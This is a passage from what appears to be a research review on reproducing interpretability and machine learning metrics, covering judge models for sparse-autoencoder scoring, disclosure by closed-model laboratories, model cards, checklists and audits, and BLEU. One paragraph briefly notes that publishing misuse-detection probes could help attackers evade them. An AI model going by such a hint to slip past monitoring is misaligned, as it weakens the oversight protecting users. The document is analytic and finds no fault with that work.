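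Publishing the full prompt can expose oddities that a summary would hide. The detection prompt in Paulo and colleagues' appendix asks the judge whether tokens are "mislabeled", although detection passages have no labelled tokens. The phrase also appears in the fuzzing prompt, so it may be left over from there. The worked examples probably make the task clear, but a team that wrote its own prompt from the paper's description would not include the phrase.

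The name of a setting may also be misleading. Chen found that in recent versions of delphi, the scoring software from Paulo and colleagues' group, setting `center_examples` to true produces passages that are not centred. The saved passages would show what the software did.

Dropping latents can change which part of the SAE the score describes. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples for each latent, they lost 51% of their latents in one model. Their average score then covers only the more active half.

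### When the judge changes or disappears

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist with five fields: the source of the texts, the way examples were selected, the number of draws, the explainer, and a measure of stability. The checklist has no field for the judge, which they kept fixed in their experiments. Paulo and colleagues varied the judge by giving three models the same descriptions to score. The table shows the median scores.

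| Judge | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The two larger judges agree closely on detection and fuzzing, but switching to the smallest lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06. In the same paper, increasing an SAE's dictionary from 16,000 latents to 131,000 raised the score by only 0.03. If two papers used different judges, that change alone could easily hide a difference between their SAEs.

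In many of these experiments, Paulo and colleagues used a version of Llama 70B that was quantized, or compressed, to 4 bits per weight. A second team using the uncompressed model would have a slightly different judge. Users of a hosted model may not know whether the provider has compressed it.

A closed judge can also limit which version of a test researchers can run. The cheaper version of simulation needs the probability that the judge assigns to each prompt token, but Paulo and colleagues report that providers of leading closed models did not supply these probabilities. In the alternative version, the judge writes out a prediction for each token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this would cost $219,100 for 100,000 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $5,500 for detection.

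A hosted judge's answers may change slightly even while it is available. When Chen sent Jev the same inputs again in two checks, fewer than 10% of the values matched exactly, although the old and new values correlated above 0.99. A small tolerance would cover differences like these, but it would not help if the model were withdrawn.

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, an outside team can't restore it from its name and settings, so the saved replies may be the only record of what the judge did. Researchers should keep each reply in full, with the date and the version label that the provider returned. GPT-4's predictions from 2023, for example, were saved and can still be used even if the model is withdrawn.

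A second judge with open weights is a sensible backup. On a set of 49 latents, Chen got a simulation score of 0.331 with Jev and 0.194 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both scores fell to about 0.02 or less when Chen shuffled the descriptions between latents, so both judges were using the descriptions. Llama is the weaker judge, but other teams can download its weights and keep them.

### What laboratories can release about a closed model

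If only the judge is closed, saving its replies solves much of the problem. A closed model under study is harder to deal with because outsiders can't regenerate its activations, though the laboratory still has several options.

| What the laboratory releases | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| the same analysis on an open model | whether the method and code work | every number for the closed model |
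| per-example scores without weights | averages, intervals, outliers and other formulas | that the scores came from the stated model and site |
| access for outside reviewers | whatever the reviewers can re-run | the reviewers' independence and the limits on their access |
| an open model with its own tools | the full measurement on that model | that the result carries over to closed models |

Gemma Scope is an example of the last option. Google released both the Gemma models and the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on them, so other researchers could find problems that the original team hadn't reported. But a score for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model is weak evidence about a much larger closed model.

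Open-model replications of Anthropic's work have the same limitation. Releasing the analysis on one open model along with the closed model's per-example scores would be stronger. Outsiders could run the code on the open model, then check that the closed model's scores have the same format and produce the published averages.

Per-example scores would also have helped the fellows who repeated Lindsey's experiment on thinking about a word. A table with the score for every sentence, target word and baseline word would have shown them how the baseline worked without revealing anything about Claude's weights.

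Laboratories could include much of this in a system card, the document they publish about a new model. A card that reports a measurement of the model's activations could also include most of the metric's specification at little risk.

| Field | A form that reveals little about the model |
|---|---|
| site | relative depth, and whether before or after normalization |
| scaling | strength of an edit as a share of the typical activation norm |
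| tokens | the counting rule, with a few marked examples |
| baselines | how the laboratory built them, and their scores |
| search | number of layers, latents and settings tried |
| seeds and samples | number of runs, with the spread of scores |
| test texts | the texts themselves, or a sample and a hash of the rest |
| raw outputs | one row of scores per example, without activation vectors |

### The case for secrecy

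Laboratories have real reasons to withhold some of this. Full activation vectors reveal a model's width, and a large collection of them might help a competitor copy some of its abilities. If a laboratory uses a probe to detect misuse, publishing the probe and its test texts could help attackers avoid it. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models. Chen could not rule out that Jev had trained on the data from Bills and colleagues, which had been public since 2023.

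These concerns apply to particular files. Most of a specification, such as the number of examples, the formula and the baseline's score, is less sensitive and unlikely to help an attacker much. Miller (2026) argues more generally in *From Reproducibility to Responsibility* that open science and intellectual property need not conflict, and that researchers need clear rules about what to share. For a closed model, one such rule could be to publish the scores and keep the weights and vectors private.

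Test texts are harder to share because both attackers and honest reviewers would learn a lot from them. A laboratory could publish a random sample, give the rest to reviewers under an agreement, and publish a hash of the full set before running the test. If it later released the full set, anyone could use the hash to check that it hadn't replaced any texts. Reviewers would still need to read the texts, because the hash wouldn't show whether they were a fair test.

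## Have model cards and datasheets made results easier to repeat?

There is no direct evidence that model cards and datasheets have made results easier to repeat. Researchers have counted how many cards exist and recorded which sections developers fill in, and one team tested whether a fuller card brings a model more downloads. None of them checked whether someone else could recompute a reported score. Any effect is probably small, because the people who designed these documents mostly had other goals.

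### What the two forms contain

A model card is a document that developers publish with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the idea after researchers found that commercial face analysis systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These errors came to light only once the systems were in use. The paper suggested a card of one to two pages with nine sections, so that people could see how well a model worked for different groups before choosing it.

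| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | intended uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | the measures and the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, how to estimate the spread |
| Evaluation data | datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
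| Training data | the same details, if the developer can share them |
| Quantitative analyses | results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | missing groups, further tests, other concerns |

Some of these details would help readers recompute a result. The suggestions for the metrics section include whether a figure is an average of five runs, and those for evaluation data include how the developers tokenized the test sentences. One of the paper's two example cards, for a model that detects smiles, names the test set (a public collection of celebrity photographs), the decision threshold of 0.5, and the method for computing confidence intervals. It omits the preprocessing steps and where to download the model, so readers can learn that the detector's "smiling" labels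 are wrong more often for older men than for other groups, but they could not re-run the test.

Datasheets cover data instead of models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The paper contains seven groups of questions for dataset creators.

| Group | Typical questions |
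|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What is each item? Is this a sample of something larger? Are there known errors? |
| Collection | How, when and by whom? Did the people in the data consent? |
| Preprocessing | What did you change? Did you keep the raw data? Is the software available? |
| Uses | What should nobody use the dataset for? |
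| Distribution | Who can get it, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who fixes errors, and will old versions stay available? |

Gebru and colleagues name reproducibility as a secondary aim of datasheets, meaning that someone without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to rebuild it. They also say that datasheets are not meant to track versions, prove what a dataset contains, or show that it measures what it should.

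If Wang and colleagues had published a model card and a datasheet with their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the model card could have reported a faithfulness of 87% and defined it as a share of the full model's logit difference. The datasheet could have listed the sentence templates and names, so a second team could have rebuilt the test set. But neither form has a place for the choice of mean ablation, the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit, or whether to average the logit differences before dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that choices like these can change the score greatly.

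### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of model cards. It covers the nearly 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of October 2022. About 43% of the models had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
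| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The evaluation section matters most for repeating a score, but even among the most popular models, fewer than half had one. Liang and colleagues found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. They detected sections by keyword and topics by software, so they may have missed some.

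Environmental impact was the rarest section, appearing in only 639 cards. AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and generate part of its card, produced the text in 542 of them. Developers may therefore be more likely to report a number when their tools record it for them.

A smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards. The difference from the earlier 15.4% probably reflects method more than progress, since the later audit seems to have counted a topic wherever it appeared in a card, and a sample of 100 can easily favour well-kept models. Only about 20% of the cards included anything about interpretability.

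Dataset cards show a similar split between popular and neglected datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Of 14,011 card files, 6,578 were empty. In the cards for the top 100 datasets, the section on biases and limitations took up only 2.1% of the text.

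### What the audits measured besides completion

In an experiment, Liang and colleagues also tracked downloads of 42 popular models whose cards were missing or very short. One of them wrote a detailed card for each model, which took about 40 minutes per card. They recorded weekly downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for a comparison group of similar models that got no new card. For one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

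Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the smaller batch only a week later, and its three-week period also included Thanksgiving. A card may bring in some users, but the result is weak evidence of this, and downloads don't measure whether users could repeat the model's reported scores.

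When Yang and colleagues had people rate the quality of dataset cards, comprehensive content mattered most. These ratings measure how good a card looks to a reader. The nearest evidence on repeatability comes from the psychology reproductions described earlier, where teams succeeded more often with packages that had a clear README, though such a README is much closer to a set of instructions than a model card is.

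The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades large AI companies instead of individual cards, includes reproducibility. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these cover whether outsiders could reproduce the company's evaluations of its model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. A company earns each point by releasing the code and prompts, even if nobody re-runs the evaluation. Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to publish evaluations but often give too little detail for others to reproduce them.

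The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter. None of the 100 indicators concerns interpretability, but a few would still help a team that uses a hosted model as the judge for an automated interpretability score. These cover whether the company explains how it versions and retires models, keeps a change log, and discloses whether it serves customers a compressed version.

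### Forms for explanation methods

Two forms cover methods for explaining a model's predictions. One of them, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), lists 36 items in five groups, covering what kinds of model a method works on, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, what private information it could leak, and how researchers validated it. For the item on reliability, Sokol and Flach recommend running the method several times on the same input and measuring how much the explanation varies.

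Sokol and Flach's worked example is LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced a prediction. Other researchers had already found that LIME's explanations were unstable, and Sokol and Flach argue that a list like theirs could have helped avoid some of these problems. That seems plausible, but the sheet describes LIME in general, so a team reporting a LIME score for one model would still have to record its own settings.

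*Saliency Cards* (2022) covers the methods that produce saliency maps. It describes each method by ten attributes in three groups: how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people interpret its output. The second group overlaps with the earlier tests of these maps on randomized networks.

Sokol and Flach planned a public website where others could submit fact sheets. They avoided calling their list a standard, partly because they thought enforcing it could discourage people from adopting it. It is unclear how many researchers outside the original teams have used either form.

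### Forms for evaluations

Several newer documentation formats describe tests of what a model can do. They are closer to a metric specification than model cards are, because they describe a measurement rather than a whole model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The comparison can identify gaps in the reports, but it cannot show whether developers have adopted the standard, because they wrote the reports before it came out.

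*Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire about a test's context, scope, structure, method and alignment. One of its three examples is MT-Bench, in which a language model judges other models' answers, much as a judge model scores descriptions of SAE latents. A sheet like this would be a good place to record the judge's prompt. But it describes the test once for all users, so two teams could cite the same sheet and still run the test with different seeds or model versions.

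*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public repository for individual evaluation results. Each record is a JSON file that software can read directly. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, a record includes the settings used to generate the model's answers and how to interpret the scores, and contributors can add the model's output for every prompt. They can also leave fields blank. A converter creates records from the output of three widely used evaluation programs, so contributors don't have to copy settings by hand.

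The project launched in February 2026. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send a score to Hugging Face, which displays it on the model's page with a link to the full record. The format is still changing. In the coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer asks about evaluations that involve several models, and the reply is that support will come later. An automated interpretability score would need that support, because it depends on the model under study, the SAE, the explainer and the judge.

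*Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets out a reporting framework based on a review of 52 papers. Its website applies part of the framework to the Every Eval Ever records and displays undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones. The site also calculates a reproducibility signal for the results, apparently from the fields in each record. If so, a high value means that the documentation is good, not that anyone has repeated the test.

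### What an interpretability score would still lack

The table compares four of the forms with the fields that the earlier sections found to affect interpretability scores.

| Field | Model cards | Datasheets | Explainability Fact Sheets | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | no | no | only whether the explanation covers data, a model or a prediction | no |
| Intervention | no | no | no | no |
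| Normalization | no | no | only as a possible caveat about input features | no |
| Tokens | tokenization, but not which tokens count | tokenization, but not which tokens count | no | no |
| Seeds | how the developer estimated the spread | no | variation over repeated runs | generation settings |
| Baselines | no | no | no | each could have its own record |
| Raw outputs | no | whether the creators kept the raw data | no | optional, for each prompt |

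Site, intervention and normalization are almost entirely missing, even though these choices most often lead two teams to measure different things. The other forms would not fill these gaps. STREAM, *Eval Factsheets* and *Evaluation Cards* document tests of a model's behaviour, which involve no layer or ablation. *Saliency Cards* describes methods in general, so it has no place for the layer used in a particular experiment.

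None of these forms has a section for the ablation, so researchers could forget to record it, though a careful developer might put all the missing details under a model card's "caveats". Every Eval Ever would probably be the easiest to extend because it already stores settings and per-prompt outputs in a format that software can check.

Interpretability researchers could also make more use of datasheets. The passages used to score SAE latents are a dataset, so they could have a datasheet too. Answering its question about keeping raw data might have led Neuronpedia to save the token marks that Chen later had to reconstruct.

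### Is recomputation the wrong test?

Defenders of model cards can fairly object that the cards were never meant to make results easier to repeat. Mitchell and colleagues list policymakers and people affected by a model among the intended readers. Those readers want to know where the model fails, and a layer number would not help them. In the 12 interviews behind *Evaluation Cards*, the importance of a field also varied with the type of reader. A card written to satisfy everyone could become too long for most people to use.

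This is a good reason not to judge cards by recomputation alone, but it applies less to auditors, who need to check numbers as well as read them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. They doubt that standardization will soon prevent misleading results, and they also recommend outside audits. An auditor checking an interpretability score would need the same details as any other team trying to reproduce it.

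It is also unclear how well cards serve the public. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. The largest developers' cards are also no longer short. Free Systems' *Model Cards* counts about 28,000 words in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, while Mitchell and colleagues had one to two pages in mind. Adding a page of measurement details to a document that long would hardly make it less readable.

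The stronger argument for keeping the two kinds of document apart is that people should write one and software should usually produce the other. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to stop and think about what they are doing. Records for recomputation are usually better automated, because a form filled in by hand can repeat a mistake that the code's output would reveal, as in the acronym project. Developers could write the card themselves, giving the score, its baseline and what the score means, and link to a record that the evaluation software produces.

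## What do audits of machine learning research show about checklists and code release?

Releasing code and data probably makes a result easier to repeat, though the most direct evidence comes from only 22 papers. The evidence on checklists covers tens of thousands of papers but is weaker, because it mostly shows what authors wrote, not whether anyone could repeat their work. None of these audits focused on interpretability, but machine learning papers often have the same gaps as interpretability papers, such as missing settings, unclear data and code that doesn't match its description.

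### One researcher's attempts at 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported trying to implement the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new algorithm. Raff counted a paper as a success if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a claimed 700-fold one.

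By this standard, 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%) succeeded. Gundersen and Kjensmo had earlier reported a rate of only 26%, but they scored the documentation in 400 papers without trying to reproduce any of the results. The two studies covered different papers, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but evidently a skilled researcher can often fill in what a paper leaves out.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Ten were, including the first five in the table. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

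| Feature | Link with success | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | positive | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Authors replied to questions | positive | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters specified | positive | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Equations per page | negative | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | positive | 0.010 |
| Authors released code | not significant | 0.213 |
| Hardware specified | not significant | 0.257 |
| Year of publication | not significant | 0.964 |

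With 26 tests, one or two would reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/26, or about 0.002. The results for equations and tables would then fail, but the other eight would still pass.

The strongest result, the link between readability and successful reproduction, is partly circular. Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, so a paper that was hard to implement scored badly by definition. He reproduced all 45 papers that he needed to read only once, compared with 117 of the other 210.

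The link between author replies and successful reproduction is also hard to interpret. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who knew their results would hold up may also have been more willing to help.

Code release had no significant link with Raff's success in reproducing papers, but he never used the code. His result suggests that authors who share code don't write noticeably clearer papers, but it doesn't show whether the code itself helps. He also left out any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. If he sometimes looked at the code because he was stuck, this rule removed failures and raised the success rate for papers with code.

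One person made all the attempts, choosing papers by interest and writing many of the implementations for his own software library. He failed on every paper that needed a computing cluster and every paper on Bayesian methods or fairness, and a specialist might have done better. One success took four and a half years of on-and-off work, so he may have stopped too soon on some of the papers he failed to reproduce. He didn't record why attempts failed, though he recalled unclear notation, missing steps and missing hyperparameters as common reasons.

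### What changes when the code is available

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited papers, using the original code where they could find it. They started with 30 papers, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

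The gap is large but based on small numbers, and a standard exact test gives *p* = 0.06, just short of statistical significance. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways. "Partly" can mean very little, since the team completed only one of ten experiments for one of the seven papers.

Attempts failed more often when the data was poorly documented, but poor documentation of the code made no clear difference. In five cases, the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. In four cases, the authors hadn't specified random seeds, and none of those attempts failed. Seeds may have mattered less because Gundersen and colleagues accepted different numbers if they led to the same conclusion.

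*Challenges in the Computational Reproducibility of Linear Regression Analyses* (Jones, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with data in health research. Of the 95 papers sampled, 68 reported that their data were available, but 25 of those 68 were missing data needed to repeat the analysis. The team then tried to reproduce 20 papers with usable data and succeeded with eight. The main obstacle was matching the variables described in the paper to those in the data file. An interpretability release would have the same problem if the paper discussed "the heads that copy the name" and the file listed only head numbers.

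### What the conferences asked for

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility programme with three parts. Authors had to fill in a checklist at submission and again with the final version. The conference expected code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require it. It also invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. Volunteers took on 173 of the accepted papers, which numbered 1,427 according to *Position* (2026), and the conference reviewed 84 of their reports.

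*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that 40% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019 and 74.4% of final versions came with code. In 2018, under half of final versions did. The conference's reproducibility programme may have contributed little to the rise between submission and final version, because some authors had probably always planned to release their code on acceptance. ICML, another large conference, had no such programme that year but strongly encouraged code, and the share of its papers with code rose from 36% at submission to 67% in final versions. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers.

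The answers were also sometimes inaccurate. When authors reported submitting code, at least one reviewer confirmed it in only 71.5% of cases. Authors claimed to define their metrics clearly in 87% of papers, yet marked error bars as not applicable in 36%.

Language research conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences. The checklist had up to 19 items, including a link to code, hyperparameter settings and the number of training runs. Authors had to state whether their paper included each item, but did not have to include it.

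Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item fell below this trend. Some of their authors may have ticked every box to get through the form. Reviewers at two of the conferences also rated how easily others could reproduce each paper, from 1 to 5. Papers whose authors reported linking to code scored 0.30 higher than the rest, the largest gap for any item. Their acceptance rate was almost the same. The ratings are impressions, because reviewers were not asked to reproduce anything.

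Rewording the checklist item on summary statistics changed the share of "yes" answers by 27 percentage points. The item had required a demanding measure of expected performance, and the revision accepted any mean, variance or error bar. Answers to a field in a metric specification could be just as sensitive to its wording.

### Did checklists cause any improvement?

The first before-and-after comparison was weak because it relied on authors' own checklist answers, which tend to be too generous. Magnusson and colleagues compared these answers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand, and found higher reporting in the answers on eight of ten items. If these authors overstated code release as much as NeurIPS authors did, the true rate would be about 33% rather than the reported 46%.

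Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoided this problem by using a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, published from 2014 to 2024. They checked whether each paper documented seven items, such as code, data splits and hardware. For each item at each conference, they compared the yearly trend before and after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

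Four of the seven trends at NeurIPS, which introduced its checklist first, are shown below in percentage points per year.

| Item | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Experiment setup | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Open code | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Open datasets | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Hardware reporting was the exception, with a steeper trend at all five conferences. The trend may have steepened because authors can describe their hardware in one sentence. Raff's study found no significant link between hardware reporting and successful reproduction, though hardware can matter when another team wants to get exactly the same number.

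The test could miss a real effect. If a checklist raised code release from 50% to 65% in its first year and the rate then stayed there, the flat trend afterward would count against the checklist. Trends also have to slow as an item approaches 100%, and ICML had only two years of data after its checklist. The safest conclusion is that most documentation was already improving and checklists didn't clearly speed it up.

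Coakley and colleagues also estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They calculated this without repeating the papers' experiments, by multiplying the share of papers with open code and data by the 86% from Gundersen and colleagues, and the share with open data alone by the 33% from that study. The estimate therefore depends on the same 22 papers.

The only recent randomized evidence comes from health research. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025), half of 130 authors got a template with reporting items built in, and half got only a recommendation to use a reporting guideline. Only 37 authors submitted a finished manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 18.4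 percentage points, which is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one.

Earlier trials had mixed results. A writing tool helped students in a supervised session, but a web-based checklist sent to authors after submission showed no benefit in a trial across 46 journals. Help during writing may work better than a form at the end, when the experiments are over and details are harder to recover. All three trials measured what authors reported, not whether anyone could repeat the study.

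Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publishing checklist answers so that authors would be more accountable, and EMNLP, a major language research conference, did so in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 of these public checklists. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question that needed an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were empty or had at most ten words. Short explanations can be adequate, but contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they used any datasets or software, but "yes" to a follow-up that assumed they had. There was no comparison group whose answers stayed private, so it is unknown whether publication helped.

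Software could catch some of these errors. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at NeurIPS 2024 of a language model that compared checklist answers with the paper. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and 70% of surveyed authors planned to revise their paper or answers. The trial had no control group, and an assistant that reads only the paper can't detect that an experiment never took place. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) similarly objects that someone who fabricated results could fill in any checklist just as easily as someone who didn't.

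### A minimum-information standard in biology

Written standards have been tested for longer in research with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Microarray results, like interpretability scores, depend on normalization and other processing. In 2001, biologists proposed MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment. Under MIAME, researchers would report the raw data, the normalized data, and descriptions of the samples, the experimental design, the array, and the laboratory and processing methods. It did not specify a format. According to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the Nature journals adopted MIAME in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public repository.

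In a 2009 study by Ioannidis and colleagues, two teams of analysts tried to repeat one table or figure from each of 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with some discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten. Outright failures occurred mainly because the data were unavailable. Most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the authors had processed them.

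The outright failures therefore occurred mainly because authors did not comply with the journal's policy, which had for several years required them to deposit their data. The discrepancies were partly due to the standard itself, since MIAME asked for the processing methods but authors could meet that requirement with a few sentences instead of the code.

Other studies found gaps of both kinds. Jafari and Azuaje (2006), in *An assessment of recently published gene expression data analyses*, reviewed 293 papers and found that they didn't report how they had estimated sample size or statistical power, which MIAME didn't cover. They also found incomplete descriptions of normalization, which MIAME did cover. Much later, *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* noted that the guidelines still don't specify which results to present or in what form. Some of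 the studies it reviewed didn't list the genes whose activity differed, with the size of each difference.

These findings show that a journal can adopt a sensible list of requirements and still publish articles that lack the most basic item on it. They don't show that MIAME failed, because nobody ran the same test on articles from before the standard. *Why Bigger Is Not Yet Better* (2005) already discussed a remedy, a compendium that combines the text, data and analysis code so that readers can re-run the results.

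### What cheap re-running changes

Economics journals have required packages of this kind for years, but checking them used to take a lot of human work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 packages from five leading journals. The model re-ran the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones and tested how sensitive they were. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

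The 78% is the share of articles with at least one discrepancy, not the share that reached the wrong conclusion. Economics articles contain many numbers. If an article had 150 numbers, each with an independent 1% chance of a discrepancy, the chance of at least one would also be 78%.

The workflow tested the sensitivity of results in 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. These results also need care, because an estimate that moves from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200%, although both values may be indistinguishable from zero. Still, no checklist would have produced this information, and a similar test could show whether a circuit's score depends on one unusual prompt.

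Other agents start from the paper instead of the code. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task removes one results figure from a paper and gives an agent an hour and a slice of one GPU to recreate it. They also trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a larger coding model. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from AI applied to science, a field outside its training.

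A high score on Replica doesn't mean the published result is right. The score averages five criteria, including good use of computing time and scientific integrity, and agents often run a scaled-down experiment. The agents also have internet access, so they may be able to find the original code.

Packages are more useful when re-running them takes little effort, because someone can then check them. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers looked at the code in only 2,255 of the 5,298 cases where they reported that it was available. An agent could run every package before publication and catch missing files, broken code and numbers that don't match the paper.

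Written descriptions remain necessary because running the authors' code also repeats their mistakes. In the acronym project, re-running the code would score the same 20 examples every time, while an agent that wrote new code from the instructions would probably have exposed the error. The package and the description can serve as checks on each other, but only if the agent writes its code before seeing the authors' code.

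Skilled agents could also hide gaps in a description. Falck and colleagues train theirs to work out details a paper leaves out, so a successful replication doesn't prove the paper was complete. Researchers could have several agents work from the same description and list every guess they make. If both the guesses and the scores differ, the description is missing something important.

### Which requirements have evidence behind them?

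The table sorts the requirements by whether they help others repeat a result, which is a harder test than whether authors comply.

| Requirement | Judgement | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release code and data | probably helps | few papers, and authors chose whether to share |
| Describe data and settings precisely | probably helps | correlations only |
| Complete a checklist | mostly changes what authors report, if anything | no study repeated papers with and without one |
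| Publish the checklist answers | untested | no comparison with private answers |
| Follow a minimum-information standard | not enough without enforcement | no comparison with articles from before the standard |
| Pass an automated re-run before publication | finds discrepancies, but untested as a requirement | the economics checks came after publication |
| Have an agent rebuild the result from the description | untested | agents may guess missing details |

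A conference could test several of these at once by randomly assigning accepted papers to a checklist, an automated re-run or neither, then asking independent teams to repeat a sample from each group. The teams would need to work without knowing which group each paper was in. The conference would measure how often they succeeded rather than how many checklist fields were completed.

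## Does fixing a metric in shared software work better than describing it?

Shared software probably makes scores easier to compare than written descriptions do, but nobody seems to have tested the two directly. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers compared poorly described scores for years before a shared program standardized most of the choices in computing them. Interpretability now has similar programs, though they leave more choices open than users might expect.

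### One translation, several scores

BLEU, introduced in 2002, was the standard score for machine translation for about two decades. It measures how many of a translation's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in a human reference translation. Both texts have to be split into tokens first, and different splits produce different matches.

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) repeatedly scored one system's translations from WMT, the annual machine translation conference and competition, changing only how the text was prepared.

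| Preparation of both texts | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| common tokenizer | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
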